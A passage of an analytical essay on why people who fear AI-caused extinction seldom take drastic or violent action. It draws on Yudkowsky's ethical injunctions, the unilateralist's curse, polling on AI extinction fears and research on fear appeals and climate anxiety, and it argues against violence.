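The 2008 essay that Yudkowsky linked to, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, concerns people who sincerely believe they have found a case in which breaking the rules would do more good than harm. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution favoured people who seized power in the honest belief that they would use it for everyone's benefit, and then used it for their own. Their descendants may feel altruistic when they are about to do something self-serving. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". Thinking harder does not reliably correct the problem, because the same brain produces the feeling of being right.

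His remedy is a rule such as "do not murder for the good of the tribe", which people should keep even when murder would be for the good of the tribe. He words it this way because a rule against murders that only seem beneficial would not stop someone who was sure that a particular murder really was beneficial. He still justifies the rule by its consequences, since he thinks that people who keep it will do less harm than people who judge each case separately. He calls this reasoning "one meta-level up".

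Philosophers ask whether someone should push one person in front of a train if this is certain to save five. Yudkowsky considers replying that no human being can have that certainty. He admits that this reply would partly evade the question, because people do face hard choices. He also would not forbid the push in a society of well-calibrated machines.

Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, he addressed the objection that people who know they are biased can correct for it and break the rule whenever doing so still looks right. He answered that the correction may be biased too. He had also noticed that people who think they are cleverer than their ethics always end up with looser rules, even though the modern world is complicated enough that some rules should be stricter.

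Yudkowsky does not treat the prohibition as quite absolute. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. A watchman had caught them on board and let them stay, and they decided not to warn him. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely would not have got the bomb even without the sabotage, but he writes of the operation that he "can't say a word against it". The saboteurs were acting for governments at war, and Germany could not easily replace the cargo. Neither would be true of a lone attack on one AI company.

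Self-distrust alone is not enough to justify Yudkowsky's rule when all of humanity is at stake. Suppose that only one in 1,000 people who conclude that they must kill someone to save humanity is right. If the other 999 each killed one person and did no further damage, their mistakes would kill 999 people for every eight billion saved. By the formula, acting on such conclusions would still be justified. Defending the rule therefore requires a further claim, either that the mistaken killers also make extinction more likely or that their victims have rights that no such calculation can override.

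### The unilateralist's curse

A person deciding whether to act is often one of many who could do the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that each consider cooling the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that it is too dangerous, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet. When many people can each take a risky step alone, whether it is taken tends to depend on the person whose judgement is most mistaken. This is called the unilateralist's curse.

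The paper also gives a real example, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people there could have carried out in the nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse can arise even if no one is selfish or generally biased towards action. When many people honestly estimate an act's value, the highest estimate is likely to be too high, and the person who made it is the one who acts.

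If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the probability that at least one of them makes the mistake is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten people and a 10 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

| People able to act | Each has a 10 per cent chance of error | Each has a 1 per cent chance | Each has a 0.1 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
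| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 | 65 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 | Over 99.9 per cent | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | Over 99.9 per cent | 63 per cent |

If each of the 1,000 people in a movement had a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding that violence was a good idea, at least one of them probably would. One attack is therefore weak evidence about what the rest believe. This calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Friends who read the same writers tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that anyone is wrong, but also means that fewer people will object when someone is.

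Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. They can start by talking to the others who could act. If that is impossible or doesn't produce agreement, a person can imagine being the most optimistic of everyone who considered the act, and ask whether it still looks good. In one version of their model, the required caution rises quickly with the number of people able to act. With four, each should hold back unless the estimated benefit is at least as large as a typical error in such estimates. An informal version of the principle is Samin's presumption against anyone who plans to risk their life over the objections of people who share their values.

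*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that people often bring up the curse to stop someone else from doing something. Inventors and whistleblowers often have to act alone, and requiring everybody's agreement would give the most timid person a veto. Bostrom and colleagues regard that as the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The curse is most serious when an act is hard to undo and affects people who have no say. Coxon resigned on his own judgment, but he was mostly risking his own money.

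Campaigners can also use the argument against the AI companies. If several companies could build superintelligence and most thought it too dangerous, the most optimistic one would decide for everybody. Anyone who uses the curse to criticise a lone protester should also accept it as an argument for regulating developers.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Expected value reasoning has a well-known problem with very large stakes. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless the listener gives him five dollars. He called this "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth a religious life. The listener may think there is only one chance in a trillion that the stranger is telling the truth, but the stranger can always name a larger number of victims, so a listener who multiplies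 the stakes by the probability will eventually pay.

The underlying view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that even a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a certain but modest good. The simplest way to avoid this view is to ignore all probabilities below some level, say one in a million. But the chance of dying on a single short drive is below one in a million, and people are still right to wear seat belts.

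In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of reasoning like fanatics. If 10^58 people might live in the future, such reasoning would justify killing a billion people today to lower the chance of extinction by anything more than one part in 10^49, a change too small for anybody to estimate. Haldar calls this "guilt-laundering". The objection is a good one against anyone who argues this way, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on such numbers. Even counting only the eight billion people alive now, a 5 per cent chance of extinction is large enough to care about.

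A single act can be reasonable even if it has only a tiny chance of making a difference. An American voter has, on average, a chance of about one in 60 million of deciding a presidential election, but voting can still be reasonable because voters know how the count works and which side their vote helps. An attacker has no comparable knowledge of what an attack would do. Someone who says an attack must have at least a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity should also consider the chance that it would doom humanity, which could easily be larger and is multiplied by the same vast stakes.

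### When the situation looks hopeless

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for his institute, called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but he meant the argument. He had come to think that humanity would almost certainly not solve alignment in time. He suggested that people stop aiming at survival and instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds the same amount of dignity whether they start at one in 100 or one in a million. People who followed this advice would do the same work as people trying to survive, but would not need to believe they were likely to succeed.

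Much of the post is a conversation with an imaginary questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world. The questioner wants to act as if the scheme will work, since everyone will die if it doesn't. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. After three assumptions with a 10 per cent chance each, they are planning for a world that has a one-in-1,000 chance of being real. He also expects their schemes to do harm, because people who dismiss every objection by saying they are doomed anyway don't find out what is wrong with their plans. They also use up resources that others could use if an unexpected opportunity appeared.

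Even on very pessimistic estimates, humanity still has a lot to lose. If it has a 1 per cent chance of survival and a desperate act halves that chance, the expected loss is about 40 million lives. The harm falls in the futures where people might otherwise have lived.

Yudkowsky also applied this to ethics. He saw no reason to break a moral rule for a plan that would fail, and said this made him relatively safe to be near while the world was ending. He was less sure about some of his self-described fans, and wrote that he had failed to teach them what he knew. His confidence that no extreme act would work came from his general experience of such schemes, which might not persuade someone with a specific plan.

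In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He objects to the attitude of dying with dignity as depressing and demotivating. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand, and playing to them means choosing moves that will win if one turns up. Yudkowsky's warning still applies, because a desperate campaigner, unlike a card player who knows which cards are left in the deck, may be counting on a chance that doesn't exist.

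By 2026 Yudkowsky was more hopeful and campaigning for a treaty. He rejected unlawful violence in both periods, and in 2008 he had already given similar reasons for distrusting such ideas. That earlier reasoning counts against the suspicion that he invented the argument after the attack on Altman's home.

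## If people believed AI could kill everyone, would they not act more drastically?

Some sceptics treat the movement's peacefulness as evidence against its sincerity. They argue that people who really thought AI was about to kill everyone would do something extreme about it, and that since almost no one in the movement has, its members can't believe it. A milder version of the objection is to ask why anyone who expects the world to end still goes to work.

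### The hidden premises

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If these people truly believed that AI would probably kill everyone, they would do something extreme.
2. They have done nothing extreme.
3. Therefore they do not truly believe it.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if both premises are. The second premise is true of most people in the AI safety movement, though not of the hunger strikers. The first is weaker because it depends on several further assumptions. The person must be able to carry out the extreme act, and it must have a reasonable chance of working without making the catastrophe more likely. No other consideration, such as a moral rule or a duty to one's children, can rule it out. People must also do what their beliefs give them reason to do, but many people who know that smoking kills still smoke.

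Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions can believe in the danger and stay peaceful. Yudkowsky, for example, does not believe violence would work. The assumptions are more reasonable for milder acts. A programmer who fears extinction can usually look for work on AI safety without breaking a moral rule or provoking a backlash. The argument is therefore stronger against someone who has changed nothing than against someone who has only refrained from violence.

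Even if every assumption were true, the argument would show only that campaigners are insincere, not that AI is safe.

### Wyeth's explanation

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, finds the argument infuriating. He believes in the danger and is not violent, so he knows the argument is wrong about him. But he can't prove this to the person making it, and the conversation turns from AI to whether he is honest.

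In a short online post, Wyeth suggests that people make the argument anyway because ideas that incite drastic action are dangerous, so people who don't already hold them reject them before examining them. He compares this reaction to an immune system and thinks the instinct behind it is sound. He thinks the reaction is mistaken in the case of AI, because most people who accept the whole set of ideas don't become violent.

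Wyeth offers no evidence for this explanation, though it is plausible. It also leaves out a better reason to care how believers behave. Few people can check a technical argument about superintelligence themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust, and it is sensible to ask whether the people giving the warning seem to mean it.

### The 2023 LessWrong discussion

The LessWrong user ArisC asked when anyone would approve of violence if not to prevent extinction. ArisC used "violence" to include cyberattacks and other ways of disrupting AI research, and was not calling for attacks. ArisC was accusing the movement of inconsistency, because people who thought extinction likely would not even discuss such things.

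One commenter asked whether ArisC would say the same about vegans, many of whom regard factory farming as an atrocity but don't attack farms. ArisC thought the cases were different because extinction is the worst possible harm. That difference is real, but the comparison still shows that people can sincerely hold a strong moral belief for decades without becoming violent.

A more useful exchange was about how certain extinction is. One user argued that most attacks would make extinction more likely by destroying the trust people need to deal with the problem together. ArisC replied that anybody who said this must think the probability of extinction was below 1, and others agreed that it was. Another user then asked where a person almost certain of doom thinks the remaining hope comes from. If it comes from a treaty or from companies becoming more careful, the user argued, violence would damage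 the only thing that might still save everyone. ArisC answered that disruption might at least allow more time for a treaty. The user guessed that a very successful cyberattack would gain about a week and set diplomacy back by years.

Others replied that silence about violence is hard to interpret, because planning an attack is a crime and anyone who favoured one would be foolish to say so on a public website. Another participant had heard people attribute the case for violence to somebody else, but had never heard anyone make it sincerely.

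These are good answers about violence. They don't explain why someone who expects extinction would keep the same job, home and plans.

### What behaviour can reveal

If making sacrifices for a belief is evidence of sincerity, an unchanged life should be some evidence of insincerity. Suppose someone says that AI will probably kill everyone, and an onlooker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they mean it. That starting point is reasonable given how divided the public is. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them.

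Now suppose that 30 per cent of sincere people make no significant change to their lives, compared with 90 per cent of insincere people. If the onlooker learns that this person has made none, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of sincerity as

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.25

The table repeats the calculation for other observations. All the percentages are invented.

| What the onlooker learns | Sincere people who fit | Insincere people who fit | New probability of sincerity |
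|---|---|---|---|
| The person has not been violent | 99.9 per cent | 99.99 per cent | 49.98 per cent |
| The person has changed nothing | 30 per cent | 90 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The person has made a big change | 70 per cent | 10 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| The person has changed nothing but had few useful options | 70 per cent | 90 per cent | 44 per cent |

The absence of violence is very weak evidence that people who predict extinction are insincere, because nearly everyone is peaceful whether or not they are sincere. Even if one sincere person in 100 became violent and no insincere person ever did, learning that somebody was peaceful would lower the estimated chance that they were sincere only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. An unchanged life is much stronger evidence of insincerity, provided the person could have done something useful. There is therefore more reason to doubt a machine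 learning researcher who predicts extinction and carries on with unrelated work than a nurse with three children who makes the same prediction and carries on as before.

A person's behaviour has to be judged against what that person actually claims. Someone who puts p(doom) at 5 per cent has less reason to change careers than someone who puts it at 95 per cent. Even when someone's estimate is high, some choices are poor tests of belief. Many people who fear catastrophe still have good reason to save for old age, and nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end.

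### The calm of the researchers

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, applies a similar test to tone. He accepts that AI safety researchers believe what they say and asks why they struggle so much to convince others. One of his examples is Evan Hubinger's warning after Coxon resigned, which Wennerberg thinks Hubinger delivered like "a fun little factoid". Another is a long, carefully qualified post from November 2026, in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance of misaligned AI making normal life impossible for people within a year. Wennerberg says he and most other people would lose their minds if they believed that.

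By contrast, he thinks nobody could doubt the sincerity of Stop AI's members, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and in some cases lived in homeless shelters to devote themselves to the campaign. He suggests that the researchers have trained themselves to stay calm because they think serious people handle serious risks that way. He also suspects that some researchers find the apocalypse exciting.

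Calmness is weak evidence of insincerity, because people who work on a danger every day get used to it. Ellsberg didn't expect to live to draw a pension, but he still went to work at RAND and analysed nuclear war. People are also poor judges of how they would behave in situations they have never faced. A frantic researcher might do no better, since critics such as Weiss-Blatt already blame anxiety for some of the movement's behaviour. Wennerberg's point about communication is more convincing, because a listener who hears a dreadful prediction in a flat voice may reasonably wonder whether the speaker means it.

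### How many people say they expect extinction

Most people who say that AI could end humanity have nothing to do with the AI safety movement. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity someday. Twenty per cent said very likely and 34 per cent somewhat likely, or 53 per cent in total after rounding. The results include no "not sure" category, so people without an opinion may have had to choose an answer anyway.

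Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents had not thought hard about the question. Only 47 per cent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not say that its effect would be mostly negative. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, which means at least 14 per cent expected both this and the destruction of humanity. Both predictions could come true, since a machine need not be cleverer than people to do enormous harm, but the combination differs greatly from the AI safety movement's usual argument.

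Newer polls give very different totals. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the lowest, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a figure between the two, from the September poll that also asked about AI leaders' sincerity, which the research firm Public First conducted for POLITICO.

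| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov | AI is likely to destroy humanity at some point | 53 per cent |
| May–June 2026, Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 per cent |
| September 2026, Common Dreams | At least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63 per cent |
| September 2026, Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73 per cent |

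The wording explains much of the variation. A person can be concerned about a 1 per cent risk, and a "moderate" risk may still be unlikely. The September polls also followed Coxon's resignation, which may have raised the numbers. According to SmarterArticles, the 63 per cent consists of 17 per cent of respondents who called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one.

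If 17 per cent is right, more than 40 million American adults think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. Yet few people treat the issue as urgent. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did. On these rounded figures, people who expected extinction were only slightly more likely to give AI that priority (roughly 7 per cent, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else).

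Small protests don't mean that people want nothing done. For most people, supporting a law is a more sensible response than a hunger strike. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* concludes that "nothing happened" after the warnings of September 2026, and notes that the largest AI safety protest up to that February had drawn about 300 people, in London. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

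Many respondents may also expect the catastrophe to come long after their own deaths. Two of the questions used the phrases "some point in the future" and "someday", so a person who expected nothing for 200 years could answer yes and still have little reason to live differently now.

The polls also count against one part of Wyeth's explanation, that people reject the idea of extinction as soon as they hear it, because majorities readily agree with the idea. Perhaps they start to resist only when somebody suggests that they should act on it.

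### Beliefs people act on and beliefs they profess

The anthropologist Dan Sperber offers another explanation for why people accept a claim but don't act on it. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which come from perception and everyday inference, from reflective beliefs, which people hold because they accept an argument or trust whoever told them. A pedestrian who sees a car coming intuitively believes it is there and steps back at once. People can hold a reflective belief without fully understanding it or working out what follows from it, so it may have little effect on what they do.

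Sperber's best-known example comes from his fieldwork among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia. They told him that leopards were Christian animals that observed the fasts of the Ethiopian church. But they guarded their livestock just as carefully on fast days as on other days, because they also believed that leopards were always dangerous.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses the distinction to explain why false rumours often do less harm than one might expect. During the 2016 American election, a rumour called Pizzagate held that powerful Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. Polls suggested that millions of people believed it. Some of them harassed the staff, and others left one-star reviews, which is not how people would normally respond if they thought children were imprisoned there. In December 2016 one man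 went to the restaurant armed to free the children, but found none. Mercier thinks he was unusual in treating the rumour like something he had seen for himself.

Belief in AI extinction could easily be merely professed. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and most people know the argument only from the news. Politics may also affect who accepts it. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence, or worry about AI may have become part of being a liberal. In another YouGov survey, only 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race,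 although anyone who fears that AI will do this should also fear that a technology will.

Sperber's distinction doesn't show that the AI safety movement is insincere, because reflective beliefs can guide action too. A doctor's belief in germs is reflective and governs how the doctor works, while an astronomer's belief that the sun will one day destroy the Earth doesn't affect the astronomer's daily life. The researchers who changed careers because of AI risk are closer to the doctor. Acting on a belief also isn't always better than merely professing it. The man who went to the pizza restaurant acted more consistently with his belief than the people who left reviews, but his response was worse than theirs.

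### Urgency and restraint in the movement

The sceptics' argument is harder to dismiss when applied to people who have organised their lives around the danger. On 2 December 2026 Pho reported a gap between "AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures". Members of the movement give several reasons for their restraint, some of which are better answers to the sceptics than others.

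Many people think drastic acts don't work. Samin, for example, presumes that anyone planning to risk their life has probably made a mistake. When Reichstadter began his fast, a critic on the effective altruists' forum predicted that it would get attention almost entirely from people who already agreed with him, and might encourage others to harm themselves for the same attention. Another member was undecided about hunger strikes but thought effective altruists were far too quick to call them useless, given how little evidence there was. Someone can doubt that drastic acts work and still sincerely believe in the danger. That doubt is also convenient for anyone who would rather not protest, which is a reason to look for evidence before accepting it.

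Habit is another reason people don't act more drastically. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described most AI safety advocacy in a report as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", according to Transformer. People who have spent years building influence inside companies and governments risk losing it if they chain themselves to a door.

Friendship with the people building AI is a more awkward reason for restraint. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the demonstration outside Anthropic on the day its shares began trading. Tadepalli supported the protest and found it encouraging, but thought it was far too friendly to the company. Some signs carried inside jokes, and one read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant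 only recursive self-improvement. One participant said the situation was conflicting because "we actually like these people".

The sceptics have a point here. Liking Anthropic's staff has no bearing on whether a tougher protest would work, and members of the public who see protesters joking with them may doubt that the protesters think the company is endangering everyone's lives. But this friendliness is weak evidence of what the protesters believe. People often go easy on friends who are doing something dangerous, and a protester who hopes to persuade Anthropic's researchers to resign, as Coxon did, has a practical reason to stay on good terms with them.

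## How does the perceived severity of a danger change what people do?

The sceptics' argument assumes that the worse people think a danger is, the more they will do about it. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the 1950s, mostly by frightening people about smoking, disease or dangerous driving and then asking what they intend to do. Fear usually has a modest effect, which depends a lot on what people believe about the remedy.

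### Protection motivation theory

The American psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975. It describes two judgements people make when they learn of a danger. They judge the threat by its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their own vulnerability (how likely it is to happen to them), and weigh these against what they enjoy about carrying on as before. They judge the remedy by its response efficacy (whether it would work) and their self-efficacy (whether they could carry it out), and weigh these against the burden it would place on them. People are most motivated to protect themselves when the threat looks serious and the remedy looks effective and manageable.

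A smoker may believe that lung cancer is terrible, that smokers often get it and that quitting would help. But if the smoker has tried to quit twice and failed, self-efficacy is low and the drawbacks of quitting look large. A more gruesome picture on the packet would make cancer seem worse without changing either belief.

In the theory's terms, a person's p(doom) measures vulnerability to AI risk, not its severity. LeCun and Yudkowsky presumably agree that extinction would be very bad, but disagree about whether it will happen. Under the theory, someone with a high p(doom) who thinks no campaign could stop the AI companies would be unlikely to join one, because their sense of response efficacy is low.

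### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte, who studied health communication, published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes make people reject the advice. Her diagram in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* shows the model as a sequence. People first judge the threat, and if it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything useful about it. People who think they can will deal with the danger, for example by driving more slowly, which Witte calls danger control. People who think they can't try to manage their fear instead, which she calls fear control.

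*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) mentions four forms of fear control: avoiding the subject, denying the danger, suppressing thoughts about it and reinterpreting it so that it seems smaller. A smoker who decides that doctors will find a cure in time is reinterpreting the danger.

The two models imply different risks for campaigners. In Rogers's theory, a listener who sees no remedy stays unmotivated, while in Witte's model, making the danger sound worse can push that listener further into denial. If a speaker says that everybody will die and almost nothing can prevent it, much of the audience will probably avoid the subject.

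Both models were designed to predict whether people will do what a message recommends, such as getting vaccinated. They don't predict when a frightened person will take drastic action that goes far beyond the recommendation.

### How large the effects are

Researchers usually report these effects as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

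*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples containing 27,372 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, compared with a milder message or none. This means the average person who received a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, where 50 per cent would indicate no effect.

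In 2000 Donna Floyd, Steven Prentice-Dunn and Rogers reported a larger average effect of 0.52 in a meta-analysis of 65 studies of protection motivation theory, with about 30,000 people. That figure averages over all parts of the theory, including efficacy and response cost, so it doesn't measure the effect of severity alone.

Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Sarah Milne, Paschal Sheeran and Sheina Orbell, found that people's intentions to protect themselves correlated at only 0.10 with how severe they thought the danger was, compared with 0.16 for vulnerability, 0.29 for response efficacy and 0.33 for self-efficacy. Severity on its own therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in intentions, and self-efficacy for about 11 per cent. One likely reason is that almost everybody thinks cancer would be terrible, and people should disagree even less about extinction,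 so severity can't explain why some people go for cancer screening and others don't.

Perceived severity is more strongly related to behavior in experiments, where researchers can make the same danger sound more or less serious. In one early study of breast cancer, the high-severity message told women that many patients die, while the low-severity message told them that doctors can cure some cases if they find the cancer early. The table compares the effects of changing severity with those of changing efficacy. Most of its figures come from Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), and the last row comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton.

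| What the researchers changed | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|
| How severe the message made the danger sound | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Whether the message said the remedy works | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Whether the message said people can carry it out | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| People's own sense of risk | 0.31 | 0.23 |

In most rows the effect on behaviour is about a quarter smaller than the effect on intention, but other evidence suggests a bigger gap. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran reviewed experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. The average effect was 0.66 on intention and 0.36 on behaviour, about half as large.

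Combining fear with efficacy appears to help a great deal. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) lists a result from Sheeran's team in which the effect reached 0.98 when an intervention raised people's sense of risk, self-efficacy and response efficacy. That figure rests on only seven comparisons, so it may be too high.

### Where the models fail

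In the strong version of Witte's model, a frightening message that offers no remedy backfires, while in the weak version it is only less effective than one that offers a remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for only the weak version and could not identify any circumstances in which fear reliably backfires. They also tested three predictions about when mentioning death should change a message's effect, and found support for none of them.

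Some experiments fit the model very well. When Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella showed smokers antismoking messages in 2009, a more threatening version had no effect on intentions if the message offered little efficacy (d = −0.01) and a large effect if it offered a lot (d = 0.81). But reviews that looked for this pattern across many studies disagree with each other. A 2007 review by Natascha de Hoog and colleagues found that severity and response efficacy together added 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues found that threats changed behaviour by 0.31 when efficacy was high, but it could use only six comparisons.

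In the newest of these meta-analyses, Bigsby and Albarracín examined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and coded the two kinds of efficacy separately. Frightening messages worked better when they explained that the remedy was effective. Telling people that they could carry it out made no difference, although both models treat self-efficacy as essential. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy did no worse than messages that didn't address whether it worked.

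This is hard to reconcile with the surveys, in which self-efficacy mattered most. Perhaps a fact about a vaccine can persuade people that it works, but a sentence of encouragement doesn't make them feel capable. People who feel capable may also feel that way because they have succeeded before.

Messages about a danger can frighten people without changing their behavior. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) reviewed 13 sets of experiments with road safety messages. The messages frightened people (a correlation of 0.64), but had almost no effect on how they drove in simulators or said they would drive (0.03, which could easily be chance). In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a more threatening article slightly increased people's sense of threat but did not change their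 intentions. Moussaoui and colleagues gave 230 people, mostly in Mexico, one of three versions of a health course. Adding practical advice to the frightening facts did not significantly change what they intended to do.

In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, Limbu and Huhmann (2024) found that only 18 of 38 studies reported a significant increase in people's intention to get vaccinated. Vaccination should be a favourable case for fear appeals, because it is quick and it works. Hardly any of the studies they reviewed recorded whether people then got vaccinated.

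Extinction is a much less favourable case than vaccination because one person's response, even an excellent one, will almost certainly not prevent it, so response efficacy is low. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear works better for one-time actions than for ongoing ones, which suggests it should be better at getting people to attend a march than to change careers. No experiment in these reviews tested as great a sacrifice as giving up a career.

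### Concern and anxiety about climate change

Climate change is the best-studied global danger. In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys of 2,087 people in the UK from 2022 and 2023. They measured concern with four questions about worry, urgency and the seriousness of the threat, and measured anxiety more strictly, by asking how often thoughts of climate change interfered with activities such as sleep, work or time with friends. By this measure, 37 per cent had no climate anxiety, 49 per cent had mild anxiety and 14 per cent had high anxiety.

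Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to do various things in the next year. Private behaviour included eating a vegan diet and living without a car. Activism meant supporting disruptive but non-violent protests, joining community action and persuading friends or relatives to cut their emissions. The table shows how much each factor added to these ratings after adjusting for age, gender and education.

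| Difference between respondents | Private behaviour | Activism |
|---|---|---|
| One point more concern | +0.34 | +0.51 |
| One point more concern, at the same level of anxiety | +0.25 | +0.36 |
| Mild anxiety rather than none | +0.35 | +0.63 |
| High anxiety rather than none | +0.75 | +1.23 |

People who were more worried expected to do more, and the difference was greater for activism than for private behaviour. Even those whose worry kept them awake did not, on the whole, seem paralysed by it. This doesn't refute Witte's model, because the survey did not ask whether respondents thought their actions would work, and the anxious ones may have been more hopeful than their answers suggest.

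Wolstenholme and colleagues conclude that climate anxiety may encourage action. But their data could also mean that campaigning makes people anxious by exposing them to bad news. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and people tend to overestimate how much they will do. Results elsewhere vary. A survey of 32 countries linked climate anxiety to environmentally friendly behaviour in 25 of them, but to activism in only 12. Two American studies found no link with behaviour, and in Australia more anxious people took less part in collective action.

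The British activism scale measures support for disruption at most, so it provides little evidence about people who would break the law themselves. *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren, 2024) reports four studies that came closer to measuring this, with 1,027 people in Germany, most of them young and many of them students. In the second study, 298 people rated their willingness to take part in peaceful activities, such as demonstrations, and in confrontational ones, such as blocking factories or damaging property. They also rated the "existential risk" of climate change, by which the researchers meant the extinction of species and harm to people's lives, not the end of humanity.

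People who saw a greater climate risk were more willing to take peaceful action (a coefficient of 0.33 on five-point scales). The link with confrontation was weaker, at 0.12, and could have been due to chance. Willingness to confront was instead related to expecting arrest or police violence (0.17). Thinking of oneself as a climate activist was the best predictor of both, at 0.51 for peaceful action and 0.65 for confrontation.

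Uysal and colleagues then tried to test whether seeing a greater danger makes people act, using invented newspaper articles. One version described climate change as more destructive than scientists had expected and another as less so, but readers of the two versions were almost equally worried (3.93 and 3.87 out of 5). Changing how soon the disaster would come did not work either. Articles about police violence changed how risky protest seemed, but not how willing people were to join one. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that seeing a greater climate danger makes people act, and the failure of the climate articles suggests that strongly held beliefs about the danger are hard to shift.

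### Who would take radical action?

One simple explanation for drastic action is that it comes from the same concern as ordinary activism, but stronger. Worried people sign petitions, more worried people march, and the most worried glue themselves to roads. If this is right, whatever predicts marching should predict lawbreaking even more strongly.

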